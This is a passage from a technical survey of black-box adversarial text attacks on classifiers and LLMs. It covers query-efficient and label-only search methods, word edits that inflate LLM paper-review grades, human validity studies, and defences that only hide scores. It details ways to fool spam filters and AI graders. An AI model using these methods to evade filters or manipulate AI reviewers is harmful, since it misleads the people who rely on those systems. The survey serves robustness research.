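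Against DistilBERT on IMDB, the sentence-based version needed 362 queries, compared with 484 for BinarySelect and 425 for deletion. All three succeeded on 98% or 99% of texts. Belde and colleagues highlight the saving of about a quarter over BinarySelect, but the saving over deletion is 15%.

They also attacked Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024. The attack clearly worked, but the reduction in queries found on smaller models largely disappeared. On IMDB, deletion needed 430 queries and succeeded on 98% of texts, while the sentence-based versions needed 436 to 459. The variant that chooses the number of segments according to the length of the text needed the fewest queries, 415, and also reached 98%. Against GPT-2, however, that variant succeeded on only 69% of texts, compared with 90% for deletion.

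### Learning importance during the search

Lee and colleagues use the same queries to find important positions and to test replacements. Their method, Bayesian optimisation, fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the texts and scores seen so far. For any untested text, this model predicts a score and how uncertain the prediction is. The attack chooses its next queries by their expected improvement,

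E[max(g(x′) − g*, 0)],

where g(x′) is the margin by which the strongest wrong label beats the correct one, and g* is the highest margin found so far. A text with a mediocre prediction can still be worth a query if the prediction is uncertain enough.

The predictions depend on how similar the model considers two texts x and x′ to be:

K(x, x′) = σ² · ∏ exp(−d_i/β_i).

Here d_i is 1 if the texts have different words at position i and 0 otherwise, and σ² is a constant. The attack estimates each β_i from the scores. If β_i is 10, a difference at that position multiplies the similarity by 0.90, so the model predicts little change in the score. If β_i is 0.5, the factor is 0.14. A small β_i therefore marks an important position, and the attack can revise its estimates as the text changes.

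For long texts, Lee and colleagues divide the words into blocks. They delete each block once to decide where to begin, and later rank the blocks by the sum of 1/β_i. After the label flips, the attack uses more queries to look for a successful text with fewer changes.

Against BERT on IMDB with WordNet substitutes, the attack needed 449 queries, compared with 1,672 for PWWS. It also had a higher success rate (99.6% versus 97.6%) and changed a smaller share of words (4.1% versus 4.5%). In a separate comparison with the attention-and-hashing attack, it needed 372 queries instead of 557 and succeeded on 98.9% of texts instead of 96.3%.

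Many of the remaining queries can come from a final stage that reduces the number of changes to the text. On MR, the attack on BERT needed 94 queries per text with this stage and 25 without it, and the success rate was 88.3% either way.

The method assumes that texts with the same words at the important positions get similar scores, but not that importance transfers from another model. It requires more computing by the attacker, because the time to fit the statistical model grows with the cube of the number of stored texts. Lee and colleagues limit this time by fitting the model to a varied sample of earlier queries. Against XLNet-large, a bigger transformer, their attack still found adversarial examples in less time than PWWS.

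Some targets still take thousands of queries. On AG News with HowNet substitutes, the attack on BERT took 5,176 queries per text, far fewer than the 65,860 that particle swarm optimisation took, but still more than most outside attackers could make.

### Success within a fixed limit

An attacker with a limited number of queries needs to know how many texts an attack can change within that limit. Maheshwary and colleagues tested this on 500 texts per dataset, allowing at most 1,000 queries per text. On IMDB, their attack produced at least 200 more adversarial examples than the best competing method against both BERT and an LSTM. On Yelp, it produced at least 100 more against BERT.

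A more thorough search can be worthwhile when more queries are available. PARSE, Zhan and colleagues' search method, groups words with unstable importance rankings and searches for replacements for each group together. Against a convolutional network on Yelp with HowNet substitutes, PARSE succeeded on 93.2% of texts with 378 queries when it kept one partial solution, and on 96.8% with 1,065 when it kept eight. Deletion ranking reached 91.6% with 234 queries, and full greedy search reached 96.4% with 3,327. PARSE also needed far fewer queries than beam search, the genetic algorithm and the particle swarm in the same test.

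Two attacks from 2026, *LBA* and *PivotAttack*, are designed for small query budgets, but both use only the predicted label.

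## Targets that return no usable confidence score

When a target returns only a label, the attacker cannot see the small changes in confidence that guide a score-based attack. In the toy review, even deleting "awful", the most important word, lowers the probability of "negative" only from 0.870 to 0.599, so the label stays the same. None of the seven deletions changes the label, so the attacker cannot use them to rank the words.

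Greedy and genetic search run into the same problem. None of the six single replacements flips the label, so greedy search has no basis for choosing among them. The three replaceable words allow 26 changed texts, and only the three that contain both "slow" and "lengthy" flip the label. The other 23 have the same fitness, so a genetic algorithm would choose parents among them at random.

### Starting from a text that already fools the model

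*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* reverses the direction of the search. Its attack, which some later papers call HLBB, first changes many words at random until the label flips. It then makes the text as similar to the original as it can while keeping the wrong label.

1. The attack picks 30% of the words at random and replaces them one by one with random synonyms. These come from the 50 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings and must have the same part of speech. It stops when the label flips or when it has replaced all the chosen words.
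2. It tests what happens when each replaced word goes back to the original. Among the restorations that leave the label wrong, it starts with the one that makes the text most similar to the original, and continues until the next one would bring back the correct label.
3. It runs a genetic algorithm on the remaining changes, with 30 members and at most 100 generations.

The fitness in the last step is the similarity between the changed text and the original, which the attacker can compute with the Universal Sentence Encoder. The attack uses the target's label only to determine whether a text may stay in the population. To mutate a text, the attack first tries to restore an original word. If that brings back the correct label, it tries all the synonyms at that position and keeps the text most similar to the original that the target still misclassifies.

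In the toy review, replacing all three words with random substitutes flips the label one time in four, as in "A slow, lengthy film with lousy pacing". The attack can then restore "awful" and keep the label flipped, but it can't restore either of the other words. It ends with the same two replacements that full greedy search found using scores.

Against BERT on IMDB, the random replacements alone changed 20.1% of the words and gave an average similarity of 0.60. Restoring words cut the changes to 6.0%, and the genetic algorithm cut them further to 3.1%, with a similarity of 0.89. Without the restoration step, the genetic algorithm was at least five times slower.

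The complete HLBB attack left BERT with 1.1% accuracy on IMDB and 7.4% on MR. TextFooler, which uses scores, left it with 13.6% and 11.5% and changed more words. But HLBB, unlike TextFooler, sets no minimum similarity to the original text, so these results don't show that scores are useless. On SNLI, the average similarity after HLBB was only 0.45.

The paper also gives no query counts, and they may be high. The attack can mutate each position up to 25 times, and each mutation can take 51 queries, one for the original word and 50 for synonyms. With six changed words, mutation alone could take up to 7,650 queries.

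### Finding the words that hold the label in place

*PivotAttack* starts from the original text and looks for a small set of words that keeps the label stable. It masks other words at random and records how often the label survives. For a set of words S, the quantity it estimates is

p_S = the probability that the label stays the same when all the words in S stay and the attack masks others at random.

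The fraction of random maskings that leave the label unchanged works something like a score. Suppose the attack masks each word of the toy review outside S with probability 1/2. If S is empty, the label stays the same 62.5% of the time. If S contains only "dull" or only "tedious", it stays the same 75% of the time. If S contains only "awful", it always stays the same, because that word's weight (1.5) is enough to outweigh the bias (−1.4). The attack can therefore identify the word with the largest weight from labels alone.

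The attack builds S one word at a time until p_S is very likely to exceed a threshold. In the MR sentence "shaping one great character interaction throughline", it picked "great" first and then added "character". Once S is built, the attack replaces its words with near neighbours from the counter-fitted embeddings and, if queries remain, moves on to other words. In the toy review, both this attack and the deletion ranking would start with "awful", the word with the weakest substitutes.

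Sampling takes many queries. Dividing 100 queries equally among the words of a 20-word sentence gives each word five, too few to reliably tell 75% from 100%. PivotAttack therefore treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines. Each candidate set is a machine, and each query is one play. The attack keeps a range of plausible values for every set and uses its next queries on promising and doubtful sets whose ranges still overlap. It also stops early on texts whose label stays the same under almost any masking.

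The table gives success rates under a limit of 100 queries. In each setting, the "best rival" is the most successful of seven other label-only attacks.

| Target | Yelp: PivotAttack | Yelp: best rival | MR: PivotAttack | MR: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 16.8% | 14.5% | 50.6% | 48.3% |
| BERT | 9.7% | 9.7% | 47.5% | 41.3% |
| Gemma 3, not trained for the task | 39.8% | 38.6% | 62.2% | 60.3% |
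| Qwen2.5, not trained for the task | 16.1% | 14.1% | 44.1% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5, trained for the task | 3.9% | 3.7% | 32.1% | 30.0% |

The 14.5% result came from TextHacker, a 2022 attack that combines local search with a record of its earlier attempts. TextHacker changed 5.9% of the words, compared with 1.4% for PivotAttack. The 2.3-point difference in success is less impressive, because with 1,000 texts per dataset it is only about 1.4 standard errors, if the two results are treated as independent samples. PivotAttack also did worse than other attacks in some settings. On Amazon reviews, for example, HyGloadAttack succeeded against BERT on 16.3% of texts and PivotAttack on 15.5%.

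Choosing the right words accounts for only a small part of the attack's success. Replacing S with a random set of words lowered the success rate against the LSTM from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp and from 50.6% to 46.0% on MR.

The target's training mattered much more. PivotAttack succeeded on 93.5% of Yahoo Answers questions when Qwen2.5 classified them without special training, and on 46.2% after that training. The dataset has ten topics, so a model without this training may often be nearly undecided between two of them, in which case almost any change can flip the label. The version of Qwen2.5 tested has only 1.5 billion parameters.

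### Sampling changes under a small limit

*LBA* begins with HLBB's random replacements but improves the text differently. It repeatedly proposes a random synonym at one of the changed positions and decides whether the new text is worth a query. For this it uses a version of Metropolis-Hastings sampling, which usually moves to better candidates but sometimes accepts worse ones. The value of a candidate x′ is

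π(x′) = A(x′) · Q(x′, x).

A is larger if changes at that position have often appeared in texts that fooled the target. Q measures quality, with half its weight on changing fewer words, a quarter on sentence similarity, and the rest on grammar and fluency. The attack queries the target only about candidates it accepts, so rejecting poor ones uses no queries. Unlike a greedy search, it can also return to a position it has already changed.

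The next table shows the results against BERT under the smallest query limits. TextFooler had access to scores, while the other attacks had access only to labels. TextHoaxer, which optimises a matrix of changes to the word vectors, changed the fewest words of the label-only attacks other than LBA.

| Dataset | Query limit | TextFooler: success | Label-only attacks: success | LBA: words changed | TextHoaxer: words changed |
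|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 13.7% | 90.7% | 14.0% | 21.6% |
| AG News | 100 | 16.1% | 78.0% | 14.3% | 25.4% |
| Yelp | 200 | 32.2% | 97.1% | 8.2% | 17.2% |
| IMDB | 400 | 40.3% | 87.3% | 4.2% | 14.1% |

The paper reports a single success rate for all the label-only attacks, presumably because they all start with the same random replacements, which determine whether they succeed. LBA therefore improves on the others by changing fewer words, but it fools BERT no more often.

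The label-only attacks succeeded more often than TextFooler, although they had less information. TextFooler needs about 216 of its 400 queries on IMDB to rank the words of an average review, while random replacement changes a word with every query. The label-only attacks could also accept a heavily changed text that TextFooler's sentence check might have rejected. With 600 queries on Yelp, TextFooler reached 80.1%, compared with 99.6% for the label-only attacks.

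Success rates depend heavily on how many words an attack may change. Both papers tested LeapAttack, another label-only method, against BERT on MR with 100 queries. It succeeded on 93.6% of sentences and changed 17.0% of the words in *LBA*'s experiments, compared with 37.6% and 5.0% in *PivotAttack*'s. The most likely reason is that *PivotAttack* set a stricter cap on changed words, so the two papers' success rates are not comparable.

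Some of the flipped labels may also be correct for the altered text. When ten volunteers labelled the MR sentences that LBA had altered, they gave the original label only 70.4% of the time.

The LBA paper also tests attacks on large language models asked to classify texts. With 50 queries per MR sentence, the label-only attacks flipped about nine in ten of Llama 2's labels and about seven in ten for a model the paper calls GPT-4o. LBA changed 14.9% of the words for Llama 2 and 19.8% for the other model. It is unclear which OpenAI model was attacked, because the identifier in the paper belongs to a small text-to-speech model.

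### Getting a score from a large language model

When the target is a large language model, an attacker can sometimes get a confidence score as well as a label. The attacker can use the probabilities of the label tokens, ask the same question many times and count the answers, or ask the model to state its confidence.

| Source of the score | Queries to score one text | Queries to rank a 215-word review | Main weakness |
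|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 1 | 216 | Some interfaces do not return them |
| Share of 25 sampled answers | 25 | 5,400 | Sampling noise |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 216 | The number often stays the same |

Token probabilities are the closest match to an ordinary classifier's score. If the model's next-word probabilities are 0.78 for "negative" and 0.12 for "positive", the score for "negative", ignoring all other words, is 0.78/(0.78 + 0.12), or about 0.867.

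*LBA* claims that most real-world interfaces return no scores, but it doesn't cite a survey of them. Token probabilities are available for some OpenAI models, but an interface may list only the few most probable tokens, and the list may omit the wrong label when the model is very confident. If a model reasons before answering, the probability of its final label also depends on that reasoning, which can differ from one run to the next.

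Sampling works with any model whose answers vary. If the true probability of a label is p and the attacker takes k samples, the standard error of the observed share is

√(p(1 − p)/k).

If an attacker estimates a label's probability from its share of 25 sampled outputs, the standard error is about 0.10 when the probability is near 0.5. A deletion score is the difference between two such shares, so its standard error is larger, about 0.14 when both probabilities are near 0.5.

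The drops in the toy review are 0.271 for "awful", 0.159 for "dull" and 0.120 for "tedious". With 25 samples per text, the drop for "awful" is about 2.3 standard errors above zero, but the drop for "tedious" is only 1.1. The order of "dull" and "tedious" is little better than chance, because their drops differ by 0.039 and the standard error of that difference is 0.125. The attacker would need about 1,000 samples per text for the difference to equal two standard errors.

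Most words in a long review probably matter much less than these. An attacker would need 20,000 samples for each text to detect a drop of 0.01 near 0.5 with the same certainty. If a model is confident enough to give the correct label 99% of the time, all 25 samples will agree in 78% of cases, and the ranking is often as flat as it would be with labels alone.

Noise also distorts the choice of substitutes, because the search keeps whichever candidate has the best estimate. Suppose 50 substitutes all leave the probability at exactly 0.5. If the attacker samples each one 25 times, the lowest observed share will be about 0.28 on average. A greedy search would accept that substitute as a large improvement, although it has no effect. The attacker can reduce this error by sampling the apparent winner again, but this takes more queries.

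### Confidence stated in words

An attacker can get a confidence score with one query by asking the model to state it, but that number doesn't have to behave like a probability. A language model choosing between two labels can answer with one of them while stating only 30% confidence in it. A search that lowers stated confidence may therefore never change the label.

*Confidence Elicitation* (2025) uses the model's stated confidence to guide word substitutions, without access to its internal probabilities. According to the paper, the stated confidence falls over successive substitutions and the prediction eventually changes.

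Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much such attacks lower a model's stated confidence. They adapted TextFooler to rank words by how much the stated confidence falls when each is removed, and then replaced them with synonyms. They tested the attack on Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 with general, medical and yes-or-no questions. On average, it lowered the stated confidence on 29.3% of questions, with a drop of 18.5 points on those questions. It also changed 22.2% of the answers that had been correct.

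The attack's success depended heavily on the format of the question. When GPT-3.5 gave only an answer and a number, the attack lowered the number on 3.5% of questions in two of the datasets and 14.0% in the third. When the model also had to state a confidence for each step of its reasoning, the figures were between 44.5% and 59.0%. A plain request for a number therefore often gives an attacker who wants to rank words little more information than a label would.

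Random editing did better than the ranked attack, lowering the confidence on 42.5% of questions and changing 42.0% of the correct answers. But the random attack could also delete words or swap neighbouring ones, and deleting a word can change a question's meaning. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against ranking by stated confidence, though it provides no evidence that the ranking helps.

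### Changing the grades of a language model

When a model grades texts, an attacker can use the grade in place of a confidence score. *Breaking the Reviewer* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models that reviewed scientific papers. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Small-3.1 graded each paper from 1 to 10 on eight aspects, such as originality and clarity. The attacks tried to raise the sum of the eight grades.

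Trying changes throughout a paper would take too many queries. The researchers therefore asked the model to review the original paper and allowed changes only where the paper's wording also appeared in the review, assuming the model had attended to those parts. The attacks ranked at most 50 words and tried at most 15 substitutes for each.

An attack counted as successful if the total rose by at least one point. The results are for papers submitted to a machine-learning conference between 2020 and 2023.

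| Target | TextFooler: success, average rise, queries | BERT-Attack: success, average rise, queries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89%, 3.8 points, 47 | 87%, 3.6 points, 54 |
| GPT-4o | 92%, 4.7 points, 52 | 89%, 4.7 points, 56 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 85%, 3.0 points, 58 | 71%, 2.4 points, 56 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 91%, 3.9 points, 58 | 90%, 4.2 points, 66 |

A rise of one point is small when the total can range from 8 to 80, so the success rates are less alarming than they sound. The query counts are surprisingly low. Ranking 50 words by deletion would take about 50 queries, so the attacks must have ranked fewer words or tried very few substitutes.

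Part of the rise may be due to chance. The models ran at a temperature of 0.3, which lets their answers vary, and the attack kept the edit with the highest total. If an unchanged paper's total had a standard deviation of two points between gradings, the best of ten gradings would be about three points above the average and would beat a single earlier grading by at least one point roughly 80% of the time. Lin and colleagues do not report how much the grades of unchanged papers vary, so readers cannot tell how much of the rise came from the edits.

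They argue that a statistical test rules out random variation, because grades were significantly higher after the attack than before. But the test compares an ordinary first grade with one that the search selected for being high, and chance alone would produce such a difference. The reviews also contained fewer negative remarks after the attacks, but this is not independent confirmation. The model wrote the review and the grades in the same response, and a response that happens to be favourable will tend to have both higher grades and fewer negative remarks. Grading the original and final versions of each paper many times, with new samples, would show how much the changed words contributed.

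## Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

An attack's success rate counts changed predictions, but a changed prediction is a mistake only if the original label still fits the altered text. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of both mistaken and reasonable label changes in attacks on BERT. Changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" moved BERT's label from negative to positive, which is plainly an error. TextFooler turned "a story powerful enough to leave the screen sizzling with intrigue" into "a story pompous enough to leave the screen sizzling with plots", and the label moved from positive to negative, a change many readers would agree with.

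*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) points out that an adversarial example defeats its purpose if the correct output changes along with the model's. Zang and colleagues call such an attack invalid, and give the example of replacing "she" with "he" to fool a model that identifies gender.

### How the search selects bad replacements

If 2 of a word's 50 candidate replacements reverse the sentiment of a sentence, a random choice would pick one of them 4% of the time. But an accurate classifier's confidence in the original label drops a lot when either word appears, so a search that keeps the candidate that lowers this confidence most will usually choose one of the two. A better classifier makes this more likely, because its confidence responds more strongly to real changes in sentiment.

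The replacement words also tend to be rare. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) reports how often the replaced words and their replacements in four attacks occurred in BERT's training data for the task. On Yelp, the median word that TextFooler replaced occurred 4,240 times, and the median replacement 19 times. On AG News, the figures were 736 and 18. Part of this gap exists before the search begins, because most words in a large vocabulary are rare. Still, many of these attacks worked by introducing words that the classifier had hardly seen in training.

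### Do readers give the same label?

The researchers who introduced the attacks reported favourable ratings. Alzantot and colleagues showed 100 altered film reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of the responses matched the original sentiment. The volunteers also compared 100 altered reviews with the originals, giving an average rating of 2.23 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). Alzantot and colleagues call this a small difference, although it is close to the middle of the scale. They give no figures for how the volunteers labelled unaltered reviews, so some of the mismatches in sentiment may be ordinary disagreement.

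Jin and colleagues had two native English speakers judge 100 TextFooler-altered texts from each of two datasets, MR and SNLI. The labels of the original and altered texts agreed for 92% of MR sentences and 85% of SNLI pairs. SNLI labels are easier to change because they depend on exactly what a sentence claims. If the premise is about a kid running in a red hat, "a kid is running" follows from it, but "a girl is running" does not. Replacing "kid" with "girl" in a film review would probably leave the sentiment unchanged.

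Zang and colleagues found a much larger effect on SST-2. For each attack they sampled 200 altered sentences, and three crowd workers voted on the sentiment of each. The vote matched the original label for 90.0% of unaltered sentences but only 65.5% to 74.5% of altered ones, depending on the attack and the target model. The drop was significant for every attack. The study found no significant difference between SememePSO and the other two attacks, but it could easily have missed a real difference of five points, which is only about one standard error with 200 sentences per attack.

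Multiplying the success rate by the share of valid texts gives the share of attacked sentences on which the model really erred. The table shows this share for BERT on SST-2. The last row is for the version of the genetic attack with looser limits on its substitutes.

| Attack | Success rate | Label still valid | Successful and valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| SememePSO | 91.2% | 72.0% | 65.7% |
| Alzantot's genetic attack | 66.2% | 74.5% | 49.3% |
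| PWWS | 64.6% | 66.5% | 43.0% |
| Genetic attack, looser limits | 83.5% | 56.5% | 47.2% |

Loosening the limits raised the success rate by 17 points but did not increase the number of valid adversarial examples. The figures in the last column are probably somewhat too low for every attack, since the workers also disagreed with the labels of 10% of the unaltered sentences.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a larger survey with 378 participants, using film and service reviews and nine attacks on DistilBERT. Participants chose the correct sentiment for 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts, though the latter share varied widely between attacks.

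| Attack | Source of substitutes | Correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Wang's improved genetic algorithm | Counter-fitted embeddings | 87.5% |
| Kuleshov's greedy attack (2018) | Counter-fitted embeddings | 86.8% |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted embeddings | 85.9% |
| Jia's genetic attack | Counter-fitted embeddings | 84.2% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 71.1% |
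| SememePSO | HowNet | 63.5% |
| BAE | Masked language model | 55.4% |
| CLARE (2021) | Masked language model | 55.4% |

Only the four attacks that use counter-fitted embeddings produced texts that did not differ significantly from the originals. Two of these attacks use greedy search and two use genetic search, so the source of substitutes seems to matter much more than the search method. With BAE and CLARE, participants did little better than chance.

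The survey supports Jin and colleagues' claim that TextFooler usually preserves sentiment. Its results were worse for SememePSO, which had the highest success rates in Zang and colleagues' experiments. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), which combined human judgements with automatic measures, also found that most attacks fooled the classifier but often failed to preserve the original label.

### Do readers think the meaning is the same?

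A text can keep its label even when its meaning changes. In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

The wording of the question strongly affects the ratings. Jin and colleagues asked whether each altered text was similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to the original. They scored these answers as 1, 0.5 and 0, and TextFooler averaged 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI. Morris and colleagues highlighted the changes and asked ten crowd workers per text whether the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree"). Morris and colleagues argue that people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if one changed word alters the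 meaning. The two studies also used different texts, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

Hauser and colleagues showed workers a fragment of text before and after a single replacement and asked whether the change preserved the fragment's meaning. For each of four attacks, they collected ratings of 100 replacements on a scale from 1 to 7, and counted a replacement as valid if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree"). By this standard, 24% of TextFooler's replacements were valid, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's.

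Hauser and colleagues' best-known figure, that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning, is an estimate based on these ratings. No one rated the complete texts. They counted an attack as valid only if every replacement in it was valid, and estimated the share of valid attacks as

Σ p(i) · q^i,

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that changed i words and q is the share of valid replacements. With q = 0.24, a text with one change has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two changes 6%, and a text with three changes 1.4%. This is a harsh standard for long texts. Even if people accepted 90% of all replacements, only 35% of texts with ten changes would pass.

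The formula also assumes that the replacements in a text are good or bad independently. If bad replacements cluster in certain texts, more texts will contain only good ones than the formula implies. In the extreme case, where each text has only good or only bad replacements, about 24% of TextFooler's texts would be valid, compared with the formula's 4% or so, provided both kinds of text had equally many changes. Hauser and colleagues think their estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, partly because people are less willing to accept several changes in the same sentence.

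The low figures for meaning are compatible with the high ones for labels because a film review usually contains several signs of the writer's opinion, and replacing one with an odd word rarely reverses the overall impression. The evidence on TextFooler suggests that readers mostly still recognise the sentiment but often do not accept the new words as equivalent.

### Are the replacements synonyms?

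Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined whether replacement words were synonyms in the sense used in the text. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", WordNet lists "commend" under the relevant sense and "urge" and "advocate" under another. PWWS allows all three. Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 replacements that PWWS had made in AG News texts. Only 20.2% were synonyms in the right sense, while 75.4% were synonyms in a different sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word.

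The other sources of replacement words did worse by this measure. Of the 30 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings, an average of 0.22 were WordNet synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 were synonyms in a different sense. When BERT filled in a masked word, the averages for its top 30 predictions were 0.08 and 0.36. BERT's predictions also included an occasional antonym, while the embedding neighbours included practically none. This may explain why attacks that use the embeddings usually preserve sentiment, even though few of their replacements are true synonyms.

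Chiang and Lee's counts probably overstate how many substitutions are invalid. A program guessed the sense of each word, and a wrong guess can cause a good synonym to be counted as a mismatch. Chiang and Lee also treated words outside WordNet's lists as invalid without asking people to rate them, although a word can fit a particular sentence without being a dictionary synonym.

### Why the automatic checks miss bad words

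Most attacks rely on similarity scores to filter out bad replacements. Chiang and Lee tested these filters using a measure on which a perfect filter scores 1 and a random one 0.5. Similarity between counter-fitted embeddings scored 0.98 at telling correct synonyms from antonyms, but only 0.63 at telling them from synonyms in the wrong sense and 0.43 at telling them from other forms of the same word, such as a verb in the wrong tense. Raising the similarity threshold therefore tends to favour grammatical errors over real synonyms.

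Sentence encoders can miss a change of meaning because they give similar vectors to texts that share most of their words, even when the remaining words differ in meaning. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in news texts and measured the similarity to the original with the Universal Sentence Encoder. Antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did. Even with random common words, the similarity stayed roughly above 0.80, while attacks often set the minimum at about 0.85 or lower.

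Grammar checkers also miss many errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, LanguageTool, a widely used checker, found an average of only 0.97 errors.

An attack that tests many candidates against an imperfect filter will also tend to find the filter's mistakes. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) therefore proposes attacking the constraints directly. Chiang and Lee describe one such attack, which replaces words with antonyms while keeping the encoder's similarity score as high as possible.

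### Success rates under stricter checks

Morris and colleagues used human ratings to choose stricter thresholds for TextFooler. They raised the minimum word similarity to 0.9 and the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98, using a different encoder to measure sentence similarity. They also added a grammar check with LanguageTool. The table shows the results against BERT.

| Dataset | Success before | Success after | Meaning preserved, 1 to 5: before | Meaning preserved: after |
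|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | Not rated | Not rated |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | Not rated | Not rated |

The word-similarity threshold accounted for most of the drop in success rates. Without it, they rose to between 53% and 87%, whereas removing the grammar checker raised them by less than two points. With the strict thresholds on MR, a more thorough search using a genetic algorithm raised the success rate only from 10.6% to 12.0% and needed 4,432 queries instead of 27.

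The remaining 5% to 15% is not a reliable estimate of how many valid adversarial examples exist. Hauser and colleagues object that the thresholds also exclude replacements that people accept. But an average rating of "agree" can include individual texts that people would reject, and Chiang and Lee found that many of the remaining changes were ungrammatical forms of the same word.

Hauser and colleagues also found that much of TextFooler's success depends on checking each new text against the previous version instead of the original. They changed it to check against the original, then raised the thresholds. They started from a minimum word similarity of 0.5, not the 0.7 in Jin and colleagues' paper, and used Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words.

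| Version of TextFooler | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Usual version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Same thresholds, compared with the original text | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| Word similarity 0.7, sentence similarity 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| Word similarity 0.8, sentence similarity 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

On AG News, comparing each altered text with the original lowered the attack success rate by 60 percentage points, far more than later raising the thresholds did.

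### Undoing attacks with random replacements

Hauser and colleagues also tried to recover the correct label after an attack. Their post-processing step makes eight copies of each incoming text and replaces 40% of the words in each copy, apart from stop words, with random neighbours from the counter-fitted embeddings. The classifier scores all eight copies, and the label with the highest total score is chosen. If an attack depends on a particular combination of unusual words, most of the copies will no longer contain that combination.

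Combining this with data augmentation during training cut TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 3.9% on AG News and from 90.5% to 4.4% on Yelp. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by less than one point. Success rates for PWWS and BERT-Attack, both limited to replacements with a word similarity of at least 0.5, also fell below 5%.

The attacks in this test queried the classifier without the post-processing. A real attacker would query the whole system and could look for texts that still fool it after the random replacements. Hauser and colleagues expect this to be difficult, because the scores would guide the search less reliably, but they did not test it.

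Post-processing with random replacements, without any special training, reduced TextFooler's success rate to 10.3% on AG News and 6.1% on Yelp, although it also made the classifier less accurate on ordinary texts. This suggests that many of the altered texts still contained enough evidence for their original label. If the correct label had changed for most of them, random replacements should not have restored the original one so often.

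### What an attacker needs

An attacker could reply that these standards are too strict. A spammer's message has to get past the filter and still be something people can read and act on, but it doesn't have to be an exact paraphrase. Morris and colleagues accept that the right constraints depend on the purpose of the attack. Their example is an illegally shared PDF, whose readers know someone has altered it but don't mind as long as the content survives.

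Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that spam, phishing and fake news have to fool people as well as filters. One altered fake news story in their paper mentions a "Donald Hobo", which few readers would take seriously. Their participants identified 60.3% of the altered texts as computer-altered. In Morris and colleagues' study, people judged 57% of TextFooler's MR sentences to be computer-altered, but also 19% of the originals. Both studies asked people to look for alterations, so someone skimming their email would probably notice fewer.

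The spammer's reply justifies a looser standard for meaning, but "spam" must still be the correct label for the altered message. If the new words turn an advertisement into harmless nonsense, the filter is right to let it through and the spammer gains nothing. The test is whether recipients still understand the offer and respond to it, and ratings of altered film reviews provide little evidence of that.

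## Defences, and how to tell real robustness from a hidden score

A failed attack may only mean that the search missed an adversarial example, so a defence that misleads the search can look as good as one that makes the model more reliable. According to *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021), this goes unnoticed because researchers often test a new defence with existing attacks that they have not adapted to it. This assumes an attacker who ignores the defence, and it tends to inflate the reported accuracy.

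### Scores that barely move

Suppose the owner of the toy classifier multiplies its log-odds (the total z) by 20 and rounds the probabilities to four decimals. The sign of z stays the same, so every text keeps its label. The probabilities of "negative" change as follows.

| Text | Original classifier | Log-odds multiplied by 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Original review | 0.8699 | 1.0000 |
| Without "awful" | 0.5987 | 0.9997 |
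| Without "dull" | 0.7109 | 1.0000 |
| Without "tedious" | 0.7503 | 1.0000 |
| "awful" → "lousy" | 0.8176 | 1.0000 |
| "dull" → "slow" | 0.7311 | 1.0000 |
| "tedious" → "lengthy" | 0.6900 | 1.0000 |
| "slow" and "lengthy" together | 0.4750 | 0.1192 |

The deletion scores are now almost zero. "Awful" still scores 0.0003, but "dull" and "tedious" score the same as "film". No single replacement lowers the confidence, so TextFooler keeps none of them and fails. But using "slow" and "lengthy" together flips the label, and the classifier is now 88% confident in the wrong answer.

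Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, demonstrated this on real models. A model is miscalibrated if its confidence does not match how often it is right. They made one deliberately by dividing the logits l_c by a temperature T before the softmax:

F_c(x) = e^(l_c/T) / Σ_k e^(l_k/T).

A temperature well below 1 makes the model overconfident, and one well above 1 pushes all the labels towards equal probability. Neither changes which label comes first, so the model's prediction for any given text stays the same. For DeBERTa, a transformer of about BERT's size, trained here on film-review sentences, overconfidence raised accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 54.4%.

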